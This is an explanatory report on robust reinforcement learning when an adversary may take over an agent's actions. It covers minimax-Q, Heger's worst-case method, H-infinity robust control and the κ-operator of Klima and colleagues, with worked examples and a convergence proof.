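# Reinforcement learning when an adversary may take control of the next state: value computation and robust policies

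## How an agent values its next state, and what changes if someone else may act there

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent picks an action, receives a number that scores the result, and reaches a new situation where it must pick again. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its choices to collect a higher total. The standard methods estimate the value of each new situation by assuming that the agent itself will choose what happens there. If an adversary may act there instead, the same situation can be worth far less, and the best action now may be different. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*. They had in mind air traffic, communication networks and power grids, where an attack on a few components,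 or their failure, can destabilise the whole system.

### States, rewards and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects them. A policy π gives the probability π(s,a) of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state.

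The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of its future rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. A task that always ends after a few steps does not need discounting, so γ can be 1.

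Two quantities summarise the future. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from s onward. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return after action a in state s. Each determines the other:

Q(s,a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) Q(s,a)

Here E is the average over the possible rewards and successor states. The second equation contains a policy, so a state's value depends on who acts there and how. The rest of the report builds on this dependence.

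A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot calculate these averages. Temporal-difference learning estimates them from experience. After each step the agent corrects one entry in its table of action values:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a) ]

The expression r + γV(s′) is the target, and the step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. With α = ½ and a constant target of 10, an estimate that starts at 0 moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The agent can learn before the task ends because it uses the estimated value of the next state in place of all the rewards still to come.

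The agent has observed the reward r in the target, but it must estimate V(s′). Its table holds one value for each action in s′, so to reduce these to a single number it needs an assumption about which action comes next.

### Three assumptions about the next action

Q-learning uses the largest entry, V(s′) = maxₐ Q(s′,a), which assumes that the agent will choose the best action it knows of. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes next. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026), a tutorial, draws the same contrast between actual and best possible actions. Expected SARSA averages over the actions the policy might take, weighted by their probabilities, V(s′) = Σₐ π(s′,a) Q(s′,a).

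The rest of the update is identical in all three. Their targets would also be the same if the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, but a learning agent has to try other actions to find out about them. A common compromise is the ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning leaves the random choices out of its target, so the policy it learns about (the target policy) differs from the one that generates its experience (the behaviour policy). Such methods are called "off-policy", while SARSA is "on-policy" because its two policies are the same.

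SARSA and Expected SARSA have the same average target, but SARSA's target is noisier because it varies with each random choice of the next action. Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009), in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa*, showed that averaging over the known policy, as Expected SARSA does, gives updates with lower variance. In a deterministic environment the variance falls to zero, which allows a step size of 1.

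### The example: Ledge and Plain

A small decision problem illustrates the differences. The agent begins at Start and can move to one of two states, Ledge or Plain. Neither move brings a reward. At Ledge, one action ends the task with a reward of +10 and the other ends it with −100. At Plain, the two actions end the task with +8 and +4. There is no discounting.

Suppose the agent has tried every action often enough for its four final entries to be correct. Its choice of where to go from Start still depends on how it turns two entries into one value.

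| Who acts at the successor state | Ledge | Plain | Better move from Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, always choosing its best action (Q-learning) | 10 | 8 | Ledge |
| The agent, ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 (Expected SARSA) | 4.5 | 7.8 | Plain |
| A hostile party, with certainty | −100 | 4 | Plain |

The first row takes the higher action value in each state. In the second row, the agent picks between the two actions at random one time in ten, so it takes the worse action 5% of the time. Ledge is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and Plain is worth 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 4 = 7.8. SARSA's individual targets, which are 10 or −100 at Ledge, average to the same values.

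The caution in the second row comes from the agent's own exploration, since neither SARSA nor Expected SARSA includes a term for anyone else's choices. In this instance it leads to the same move as a defence against an adversary would. But as ε shrinks towards zero, the values of Ledge and Plain return to 10 and 8, and the agent goes back to choosing Ledge.

### When a hostile party acts next

A takeover occurs when someone other than the agent chooses the action. In the third row of the table, a takeover is certain and the adversary wants to minimize the agent's return. The rewards do not depend on who acts, so the bad action at Ledge still ends with −100. The only change is that the state's value is now the minimum of its action values instead of the maximum. The agent can therefore use a table of action values it learned without an adversary, provided it also tried the bad actions.

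In longer problems, the change in value also affects earlier states. For example, a state called Gate could come before Start, where the agent can either stop and collect 5 or go on to Start. If the agent is in control throughout, Start is worth 10, so the agent should go on. If an adversary is certain to act at Ledge or Plain, Start is worth only 4, so the agent should stop at Gate, two steps before the adversary can act.

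The agent has to protect itself before a takeover begins, because it has no influence afterwards. Learning to choose the +10 action at Ledge more reliably doesn't help if the adversary chooses the action there. But the agent can still control which states it enters, so it can prefer states in which even the worst action does little harm. The best and worst actions are 110 points apart at Ledge and only 4 apart at Plain. By going to Plain, the agent gives up 2 points if no takeover comes and avoids losing 104 if one does. Whether Plain is the better choice depends on how likely a takeover is. The κ-operator, a rule from Klima and colleagues, accounts for this by weighting the values of the best and worst actions by the probability of each.

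This kind of defence works only if the agent has a safer route. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow bridge on which a strong enough disturbance makes crossing almost impossible, even for an agent with unlimited training. If another route earns only slightly less reward, a robust policy should take it. If the bridge is the only route, no choice of path helps, and training against such a strong disturbance fails because the agent never gets a reward to learn from. The paper also shows that an agent can prepare for too much. In a grid with one rewarding goal and several cells that end the task with a reward of −1, an imagined adversary could distort the agent's movements within rather wide limits. An agent that planned against the worst such distortion avoided the path to the goal altogether.

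### Zero-sum Markov games

An ordinary Markov decision process can represent other parties only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected to this limit and proposed learning in a more general model, the Markov game or stochastic game. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, traces the model to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. In a Markov game, several players act in a common set of states, and their actions together determine the rewards and the next state. The zero-sum version has two players, and whatever one gains the other loses, so it exactly fits an adversary who wants to minimise the agent's return.

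The value of such a game is the return the agent can secure against the best possible opponent. With π for the agent's policy and π̄ for the adversary's, it is:

v*(s) = max over π, min over π̄, of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Under suitable conditions, the maximum and the minimum can be taken in either order without changing the value, a result that *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) presents from earlier theory. The agent therefore loses nothing by announcing its policy first, as long as the policy may include random choices. A pair of policies that attains the value is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. The agent's equilibrium policy also guarantees it at least this value, since a weaker opponent, or one with other aims, can only leave its return the same or higher.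 *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) credits Shapley with proving that every discounted game of this kind has an equilibrium.

Games differ in whether the players take turns or move at once. In a turn-based game each state has a single controller, to use the term in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), and the controller's action alone settles the reward and the transition. The value equation is then a small change to the ordinary one:

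V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)] where the agent controls s

V(s) = minₐ E[r + γV(s′)] where the adversary controls s

The third row of the table is such a game. The agent controls Start, the adversary controls Ledge and Plain, and the value of Start is the larger of −100 and 4.

Turns need not alternate. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, allow one player to make several moves in a row or to permanently lose the ability to act. Their examples include a fugitive who cannot act while cornered, and a computer network where an attacker controls the states in which a machine is vulnerable. They prove that a solution of the value equation yields deterministic policies that are optimal for both sides, and they give a form of Q-learning that finds such a solution. Their version keeps a maximum in every state by recording each reward from the viewpoint of the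 player who acts, and reverses the sign of the next state's value when control passes to the other player. At Ledge the adversary's best result is +100, which the agent at Start counts as −100.

If the agent stops learning before it has explored all the states, its table can overstate the return that the resulting policy guarantees. In the example, an agent that has never seen the bad action at Ledge may still have the initial entry of 0 for that action. The table then gives Ledge a worst-case value of 0, when the true value is −100.

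When both players move at once, neither sees the other's choice, and a deterministic policy may not be enough. Suppose the agent and the adversary each press left or right, and the agent gains 1 if they match and loses 1 otherwise. Any fixed choice by the agent loses every time to an adversary who knows it, but choosing by a fair coin toss averages 0 whatever the adversary does. Littman's demonstration was a simple two-player game whose optimal policy is also random. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) points out that a turn-based game is a simultaneous one in which, at each state, one player's action has no effect, so simultaneous play is the more general form.

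Takeovers work like turn-taking, even when chance decides whose turn it is at each step. One way to model them is to record in the state who is in control, so that "Ledge with the agent in control" and "Ledge with the adversary in control" are separate states. Klima and colleagues mention this option, which doubles the number of states, but prefer to include the possibility of a takeover directly in the target. Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists when the adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability. Only one of the two actions reaches the environment, so the agent can choose its best action without guessing the adversary's. The result does not extend to the case where the environment receives a blend of the two actions. Both actions then affect the environment at once, and the agent may have to randomise.

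### Where an adversary can enter

An adversary can interfere with an agent in three ways. It can replace or disturb the action, as in a takeover. It can leave the action alone but choose or distort the transition, so the agent acts as it intended but ends up in a different state. Or it can falsify the observation. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) stresses that falsifying the observation leaves rewards and transitions unchanged, so any loss comes from a poor action that the agent chose itself. According to *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), most work on robust policies has dealt with attacks on the state rather than on the action.

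## Assuming the worst at every step: minimax Q-learning

Two 1994 papers changed Q-learning so that the agent plans for the worst at every step. Heger, in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent that guards against bad luck, while Littman wanted one that could play against an opponent. Both methods combine a minimum with a maximum and are called "minimax", but they can lead the same agent to opposite choices.

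### Heger's algorithm

Heger objected that an average can hide a rare disaster. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces his example of two policies in a three-state problem. The risky policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ. The safe policy always returns 310 + 2γ. Q-learning selects the risky policy because its expected return is 1 point higher, although its actual return can be 266 points lower than the safe policy's.

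Heger worked with costs, which the agent tries to keep low. With c for the cost of a step, the update is:

V(s′) = minₐ Q(s′,a)

Q(s,a) ← max[ Q(s,a), c + γV(s′) ]

The first line takes a minimum because the agent chooses its own action in s′ and will take the one with the lowest cost. The pessimism comes from the maximum in the second line, which keeps the larger of the old entry and the new target. Each entry therefore records the worst result the agent has met after that action, assuming that it acts as well as it can from then on.

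García and Fernández give the same rule for rewards, with every minimum and maximum exchanged:

V(s′) = maxₐ Q(s′,a)

Q(s,a) ← min[ Q(s,a), r + γV(s′) ]

The first line is now identical to Q-learning's. The second has no step size and no averaging, so an entry can fall but never rise. If an action has ended with +10 on 999 tries and with −100 once, its entry is −100 and stays there. The agent could never correct an entry that started too low, so Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, require optimistic starting entries, each higher than the true value.

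They also give the equation that the values satisfy once learning is complete:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ min V(s′) ]

The minimum covers every successor state that action a can lead to with a probability above zero. How far above zero makes no difference.

### Who chooses the worst outcome?

Heger's rule does not let an adversary pick the next action, but later work has sometimes read it that way. *SQT* (Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues, 2024) prints the cost version correctly but calls its inner minimum "pessimistic", although a minimum over costs selects the agent's best action. It also equates Heger's method with the extreme setting of a rule by Gaskett, in which only the lowest-valued next action counts. In a problem with rewards, that setting has the target r + γ minₐ Q(s′,a), where the minimum selects the agent's worst action, so the next state is valued as if an adversary acted there.

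Littman and Szepesvári's general model shows how Heger's method differs from a turn-based game. A value equation has to summarise twice, once over the actions at a state and once over the successor states that may follow an action. Q-learning takes the maximum over actions and the average over successor states. Heger's method replaces the average with a minimum, whereas a turn-based game keeps the average and replaces the maximum with a minimum at states where the adversary moves. Littman had already remarked in 1994 that Heger's method treats chance as the opponent.

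The Ledge and Plain example shows the difference. Every action there has a single certain result, so Heger's learner has no worse outcome to assume. It values Ledge at 10 and Plain at 8, as Q-learning does, and goes to Ledge. A learner that accounts for a hostile controller values them at −100 and 4 and goes to Plain.

Now suppose that the +10 action at Ledge fails once in a thousand tries and ends with −100. Its average return is still 9.89, so Q-learning continues to choose Ledge. After the first failure, Heger's learner lowers its value for Ledge to −100 and switches to Plain. It values Plain at 8 rather than 4 because it still expects to choose the better action there itself.

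Heger's learner could learn to account for takeovers from experience. Suppose an adversary sometimes overrides the agent at Ledge and Plain during training, and the agent records each result under the action it meant to take. The agent then treats a takeover as a bad random outcome of that action. Once the adversary has overridden the better action in both states, the entries give −100 for Ledge and 4 for Plain, the same values as if a takeover were certain. But the agent has to experience those takeovers first, whereas an agent that takes the minimum over next actions only needs to have tried the actions itself.

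### A game with one state

In Littman's setting, the opponent is a second player that chooses its own actions at the same time as the agent. The simplest case is a matrix game, which has one state, one move by each player, and a table of payoffs. Suppose the agent must go through one of two doors while the opponent guards one. The agent gets 3 for the left door and 1 for the right, but nothing if the door it chooses is guarded.

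| | Adversary guards left | Adversary guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 0 | 3 |
| Agent goes right | 1 | 0 |

If the agent always uses the same door, an adversary who knows this will guard it, and the agent gets 0. If the agent instead goes left with probability p, it averages 1 − p when the adversary guards the left door and 3p when the adversary guards the right. The adversary will pick whichever is lower, so the agent does best when the two are equal, at p = ¼, which guarantees an average of ¾. Tossing a fair coin would guarantee only ½. The agent should use the more valuable door less often, because the adversary has more reason to guard it.

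With more actions, the agent can find the best mixture with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities π(a) and the guaranteed payoff v. The program makes v as large as possible while requiring, for every action o of the adversary:

Σₐ π(a) Q(a,o) ≥ v

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. For the two doors, the inequalities are 1 − p ≥ v and 3p ≥ v. For Littman's example of rock, paper, scissors, the solution is to play each move with probability 1/3, which gives v = 0.

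### From one state to many

Minimax-Q treats every state as a matrix game of this kind, with action values as the payoffs. Its table has an entry Q(s,a,o) for each pair of actions, so the agent must be able to see what the adversary did. After each step it makes three changes:

1. It updates the entry for the two actions: Q(s,a,o) ← (1−α) Q(s,a,o) + α [ r + γV(s′) ].
2. It solves the linear program for state s and stores the resulting probabilities as its policy there.
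3. It sets V(s) to the guaranteed payoff v.

To explore, the agent sometimes picks a random action. It also solves a linear program at every step, which is slow. Littman suggested that approximate solutions might be enough, since the program for a state changes little from one update to the next. Turn-based games don't need a linear program, because a plain maximum or minimum gives the value.

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q finds the right values, and could not supply one until his later work with Szepesvári. Their proof requires the operation that reduces a state's entries to a single value to be a non-expansion, meaning that it never increases the largest difference between two value tables. Multiplying by a discount factor below 1 then shrinks the difference in every round, so all starting tables approach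 the same solution. The maximum, the minimum, the average and the value of a matrix game are all non-expansions. The agent must also keep trying every pair of actions in every state, with a step size that shrinks neither too quickly nor too slowly.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the method on a small version of soccer. Two players stand on a grid of four rows and five columns, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both players choose to move in one of four directions or stand still, and the program carries out their moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player who was standing there. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores a point and resets the board. The discount factor is 0.9.

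A defender who stands in the way can forever block an attacker who always makes the same move in a given position. To guarantee an opening, the attacker has to choose its move at random, for example between standing still and stepping sideways.

Littman trained four agents for a million steps each. Two used minimax-Q and two used ordinary Q-learning, and in each pair one agent practised against random play and the other against a second learner of its own kind. Littman then froze their policies and tested each one against a random player, a player that followed simple hand-written rules for scoring and blocking, and a "challenger", a new Q-learning agent trained to beat that frozen policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

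| Opponent in the test | Minimax-Q, practised against random play | Minimax-Q, practised against minimax-Q | Q-learning, practised against random play | Q-learning, practised against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written rules | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Own challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four agents did about equally well against the random player. Against the hand-written rules, one Q-learning agent got the best result and the other got the worst. Littman attributed this to luck, since the better one had happened to learn a defence that worked perfectly against those rules, and a slightly different opponent could have reversed the order. Neither Q-learning agent scored a goal against its challenger, because Q-learning produces a deterministic policy and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

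The minimax-Q agents did much better against their challengers but still won only 35.0% and 37.5% of their games. The game is symmetric, so an optimal policy should win about half its games against any challenger. Littman's explanation was that the values had not converged after a million steps. The gap between the two minimax-Q agents supports this, since a fully trained agent would play equally well whatever opponent it had practised against. The challenger figures come from only one of three repetitions.

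According to Littman's retrospective, critics asked why the agent should stop learning at all. They argued that an agent that keeps adapting may not need a random policy, because it can change its habits once an opponent starts to exploit them. Littman had already warned in his 1994 paper that a devious opponent could teach such an agent bad habits and then take advantage of them. In the retrospective, he also concedes that the opponent in training influences which positions the agent sees, so an uncooperative one can leave it unprepared for the test. A later algorithm, R-Max, addresses this by assuming that rarely visited states carry the highest possible reward, which leads the agent to visit them. It plays nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

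Soccer also differs from a takeover because the opponent can block the agent's path but cannot choose the agent's move. Klima and colleagues point out that minimax-Q takes its minimum over the opponent's own actions, whereas the attacker in their model chooses from the agent's actions.

### Actor, disturber and critic

Training against an imaginary opponent can also prepare an agent for errors in its model of the world. Learning on a real machine is slow, so engineers often train an agent in a simulator, but the simulator never matches the machine exactly. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya treat this mismatch as an unknown force that pushes the system off its predicted course. The force can follow a pattern instead of varying independently from moment to moment, so they plan for the worst force rather than for random noise.

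The approach comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that deals with worst-case disturbances. The engineer wants to limit how strongly a disturbance w can affect the error z, the quantity that the controller should keep near zero. If λ is the limit, then for every possible disturbance:

∫ zᵀz dt ≤ λ² ∫ wᵀw dt

The integrals add up the squared error and the squared disturbance over time. A controller that meets this condition keeps the system stable under any modelling error that turns the error z back into a disturbance w with an amplification below 1/λ. Finding such a controller amounts to solving a zero-sum game in which the controller minimises ∫ (zᵀz − λ²wᵀw) dt and an imaginary disturber maximises it.

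Morimoto and Doya carried this game over to reinforcement learning by adding λ²wᵀw to the agent's reward. The disturber wants the total to be low, so it pays for every push and pushes only where the damage exceeds the price. A lower λ makes force cheaper and the agent more cautious. If λ is too low, the problem has no solution. Time is continuous here, so the value equation involves the rate at which the state x changes, f(x,u,w), when the agent applies control u:

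V(x)/τ = maxᵤ min_w [ r(x,u) + λ²wᵀw + (∂V/∂x) f(x,u,w) ]

The constant τ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight, as the discount factor does in step-by-step problems.

Three components learn at the same time. The critic estimates V and calculates how much better or worse the result was than it predicted. The actor chooses the control and the disturber chooses the disturbance, each with a little random variation. When the result is better than predicted, the actor shifts towards its own variation and the disturber shifts away from its own.

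Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a simulated one-metre pendulum that the agent had to balance upright. Near the upright position, the motion is almost linear, and H-infinity theory gives the exact answer through the Riccati equation, a matrix equation. The learned value function converged to that answer, and the actor and disturber came close to it. However, the agent started with a controller that already kept the pendulum stable.

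In a harder task, the agent had to swing the pendulum up from below. A standard agent and a robust one both learned to do this with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and the standard agent needed fewer swings. Morimoto and Doya then raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3. The robust agent still swung the pendulum up, but the standard agent failed. This result comes from a single altered pendulum in a simulator, so it does not show how far the robustness extends. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* later tested the idea on hardware, using a pole hinged to a moving cart and a pendulum attached to a rotating arm.

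### When planning for the worst is too cautious

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". This applies most clearly to Heger's algorithm, which gives a possible outcome full weight however unlikely it is. Ledge has a higher average than Plain as long as its +10 action fails less than once in 55 tries, but Heger's learner abandons Ledge after one failure, even if the action would succeed the next million times.

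This caution also affects earlier decisions. Suppose the +8 action at Plain has a one-in-a-million chance of ending with −1. Once that has happened, Heger's learner switches to the +4 action and values Plain at only 4. At Gate, the agent now stops and collects 5. It gives up almost 3 points on every run to avoid a small loss that would almost never happen. The rule can also leave the agent with no preference between actions. If an accident at Start can send it to Ledge whichever way it tries to go, both moves have a worst case of −100, and the agent has no reason to try for Plain. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm on a grid with a cliff and random movements, and found "extreme pessimism".

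Minimax-Q is less prone to this because it averages over chance. But it assumes a perfect opponent, so it misses easy gains against a poor one. In the soccer tests against the random player, the Q-learning agent trained against random play completed 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, while the minimax-Q agent with the same training completed 6,500. Both won more than 99% of their games, so the Q-learning agent scored far more goals in the same time.

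Designers can make the learned policy less cautious by limiting the adversary. Morimoto and Doya penalize the adversary for the force it applies, and robust Markov decision processes restrict the set of transition probabilities over which the worst case is taken.

Full worst-case planning is right against an opponent who acts at every step and can study the agent's habits, as the soccer challengers did. It also makes sense where a single failure would be intolerable, because a good average over many runs doesn't help a system that the first bad run destroys. Sometimes the safe choice also sacrifices little reward. In Heger's example, it gives up one point out of more than 300.

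When an adversary takes over only occasionally, full worst-case planning and ordinary Q-learning are both unsuitable. Gaskett compromises by valuing the next state as a weighted average of its best and worst action values.

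## An adversary who acts with a known probability: the κ-operator

In Gaskett's weighted average, the designer chooses the weights. Klima and colleagues derive the same average from a model of an attack, where the weight κ is the probability that the adversary chooses the next action instead of the agent.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the agent has just acted and arrived in s′. With probability 1−κ it still has control there and picks the action with the highest entry. With probability κ the adversary has control and picks the action with the lowest entry. The expected value of s′ is therefore:

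V(s′) = (1−κ) maxₐ Q(s′,a) + κ minₐ Q(s′,a)

Both terms use the same table. Klima and colleagues put this value into Q-learning's target, r + γV(s′), leave the rest of the update unchanged, and call the resulting algorithm Q(κ). At κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. At κ = 1 it values every successor state as if the adversary were certain to act there. Soffair and colleagues rearrange the formula so that the cost of the risk stands alone:

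V(s′) = maxₐ Q(s′,a) − κ [ maxₐ Q(s′,a) − minₐ Q(s′,a) ]

The expression in brackets is the action gap, the difference in value between the best and worst actions in that state. The agent incurs a penalty of κ times this gap for entering the state.

Q(s,a) is the value of action a once it has been carried out, so κ affects only what happens from the next state onward. When the agent has control, it takes the action with the highest Q(s,a), as in Q-learning.

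The rule also assumes that control is assigned at random, independently at each step. At κ = 0.1, most takeovers therefore last one step, and the adversary controls any given three steps in a row with probability 0.001. The adversary's minimum accounts for this because the entries it compares already include the agent's chance of regaining control. *Learning robust policies when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018) had used a Markov model of control, in which takeovers can last longer.

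### Where the best action changes

At Ledge the two actions are worth 10 and −100, and at Plain 8 and 4. The rule gives:

Ledge: 10(1−κ) − 100κ = 10 − 110κ

Plain: 8(1−κ) + 4κ = 8 − 4κ

The two are equal at κ = 2/106, or about 0.019, which is one takeover in 53 steps. Above that, the agent should go to Plain. The threshold is this low because Ledge has an advantage of only 2 points and an action gap that is 106 points wider.

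The effect on Gate, where the agent can stop and collect 5 or go on to Start, is less obvious.

| κ | Ledge | Plain | Agent's move at Start | Value of Start | Agent's move at Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Ledge | 10 | Go on |
| 0.01 | 8.9 | 7.96 | Ledge | 8.89 | Go on |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 7.8 | Plain | 7.64 | Go on |
| 0.1 | −1 | 7.6 | Plain | 6.74 | Go on |
| 0.2 | −12 | 7.2 | Plain | 3.36 | Stop |

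The adversary may now act at Start too, and when Ledge is the worse state it will send the agent there. The value of Start is then (1−κ)(8 − 4κ) + κ(10 − 110κ) = 8 − 2κ − 106κ², which falls below 5 at κ ≈ 0.159. If takeovers could happen only at Ledge and Plain, Start would be worth 8 − 4κ and the agent could go on until κ reached 0.75. Nearly all of the difference comes from the κ² term, which reflects two takeovers in succession, the first sending the agent to Ledge and the second picking the −100.

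### Other controllers, and probabilities that depend on the state

The adversary need not be a minimiser, and there may be more than one. In the general form, Klima and colleagues take a set C of policies, which includes the agent's own. At each step one policy σ from this set has control, with a probability p(σ|s) that may depend on the state. The value of a state is:

V(s) = Σ_σ p(σ|s) Σₐ σ(s,a) Q(s,a)

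The inner sum is the state's value if σ acts there, and the outer sum averages over the possible controllers. This general rule is called the κ-operator. The formula with one maximum and one minimum is the special case with two controllers and the same κ in every state.

A broken component, for instance, might pick actions at random. The average entry is −45 at Ledge and 6 at Plain, so with a failure probability of κ the two states are worth:

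Ledge: 10(1−κ) − 45κ = 10 − 55κ

Plain: 8(1−κ) + 6κ = 8 − 2κ

The choice now changes at κ = 2/53, or about 0.038. The agent can tolerate random failures twice as often as attacks, because a random choice between two actions picks the better one half the time. With more actions, the difference can be much larger. If Ledge had nine actions worth +10 and one worth −100, random failures would reduce its value to 10 − 11κ, while an attacker would always choose the bad action and reduce it to 10 − 110κ.

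Expected SARSA with exploration rate ε values states exactly as if random failures occurred at that rate, because the formula is the same in both cases. Klima and colleagues point out that an older convergence proof for agents that never stop exploring therefore also covers random failures. This equivalence also explains why Expected SARSA preferred Plain at ε = 0.1, which is well above 0.038.

State-dependent probabilities matter when some states are better protected than others. Suppose the adversary gets control at Ledge in 1% of visits and at Plain in 50%. Ledge is worth 8.9 and Plain 6, so the agent should go to Ledge, despite its wide action gap. An agent that applied the average of the two rates, 25.5%, to both states would value Ledge at about −18 and choose Plain.

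The agent must know C and p at least approximately. If the adversary is minimising, the agent doesn't need a model of its behaviour, because the adversary's choice follows from the agent's own table. This assumes that the adversary knows everything the agent knows. Klima and colleagues borrow the assumption from Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker then responds. If the adversary has some other aim, the agent needs a model of what it does in each state. Klima and colleagues leave learning such a model from experience to future work.

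### Expected SARSA(κ) and the version for two agents

Q(κ) assumes that the agent will act greedily whenever it has control. Expected SARSA(κ) uses the average over the agent's actual policy instead:

V(s′) = (1−κ) Σₐ π(s′,a) Q(s′,a) + κ minₐ Q(s′,a)

With ε = 0.1, this gives Ledge a value of 4.5 − 104.5κ and Plain a value of 7.8 − 3.8κ. Plain is better at every κ because the agent's own exploration already makes Ledge too dangerous. As ε shrinks to zero, the target approaches that of Q(κ). Klima and colleagues warn that the two algorithms can still behave differently while ε is shrinking, and can end with different policies with the same values.

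They also extend both algorithms to two agents that share a reward and control one system together. The table then has an entry for each pair of actions. An attack strikes at most one agent at a time, each with probability κ/2, and the Q(κ) version becomes:

V(s) = (1−κ) max over a₁,a₂ of Q + (κ/2) min over a₁, max over a₂, of Q + (κ/2) min over a₂, max over a₁, of Q

Read in the usual way, the formula means that the attacker picks a₁ and the unharmed partner then picks the best a₂ in reply. According to the paper, however, the order of minimum and maximum reflects an all-knowing attacker who moves last. Suppose the pair gains 1 if their actions match and loses 1 otherwise. The formula values an attacked state at +1, since the partner can always match, but the value would be −1 if the attacker moved last. The formula therefore fits a partner that can see the hijacked action before choosing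 its own, and is too optimistic for one that can't.

### Why the agent can prepare without being attacked

Learning from actual takeovers would be slow and dangerous. At κ = 0.001, an agent would visit a state a thousand times on average before the first takeover there. Q(κ) doesn't need any takeovers, because the agent learns from its own experience what each action leads to, and the designer supplies the probability of a takeover. In *Towards learning to best respond when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018), this probability is a prior belief that the system may be compromised. Klima and colleagues contrast their approach with a method by Ciosek and Whiteson, in which the designer controls how often the learner observes rare events.

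If the state instead recorded who has control, the agent would have to learn the probability of a takeover from takeovers during training. κ would also become a property of the training environment, whereas Klima and colleagues want the designer to choose it.

The agent still has to try the harmful actions itself. This is safe in a simulator, but on a real power grid, one such trial might do the damage that the method should prevent. The table also has no entries for actions that only the adversary can take, so the rule cannot account for them.

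If takeovers do happen during training, the agent must record each result under the action that was carried out, not the one it intended. Otherwise it counts the cost of a takeover twice. At Ledge, the entry for the better action would gradually fall to 10 − 110κ, and the rule would then deduct the cost again, leaving about 10 − 220κ. The agent would abandon Ledge at roughly half the takeover probability at which it should.

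The designer's estimate of κ will rarely be exact. At Start, it only has to fall on the correct side of 0.019, but the loss from a wrong choice depends on the direction of the error. If the true probability is 0.01 and the agent assumes 0.05, it goes to Plain and loses 0.94 points on average. If the true probability is 0.05 and the agent assumes 0.01, it goes to Ledge and loses an average of 3.3 points.

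### Why the values converge

The proof must show that the updates converge to the same table of values from any starting entries. For any two tables Q₁ and Q₂, let D be the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries.

**The maximum is a non-expansion.** Let a* be the action with the highest entry in state s of Q₁. Its entry in Q₂ is lower by at most D, and the maximum in Q₂ is at least as high as that entry, so the maximum in Q₂ is at most D below the maximum in Q₁. Swapping the tables gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two maxima differ by at most D. The same argument, with the signs reversed, applies to the minimum.

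**The weighted average is a non-expansion.** The maxima differ by at most D, and so do the minima, so V₁(s) and V₂(s) differ by at most (1−κ)D + κD = D.

**Discounting makes the full update a contraction.** Let T be the operation that replaces every entry with its expected target:

(TQ)(s,a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

When we apply T to both tables, the rewards cancel in the difference. Averaging over successor states cannot increase D, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so the new tables differ by at most γD. At γ = 0.9, 22 rounds reduce the difference to less than a tenth of its original size. Therefore, exactly one table satisfies Q = TQ, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting table.

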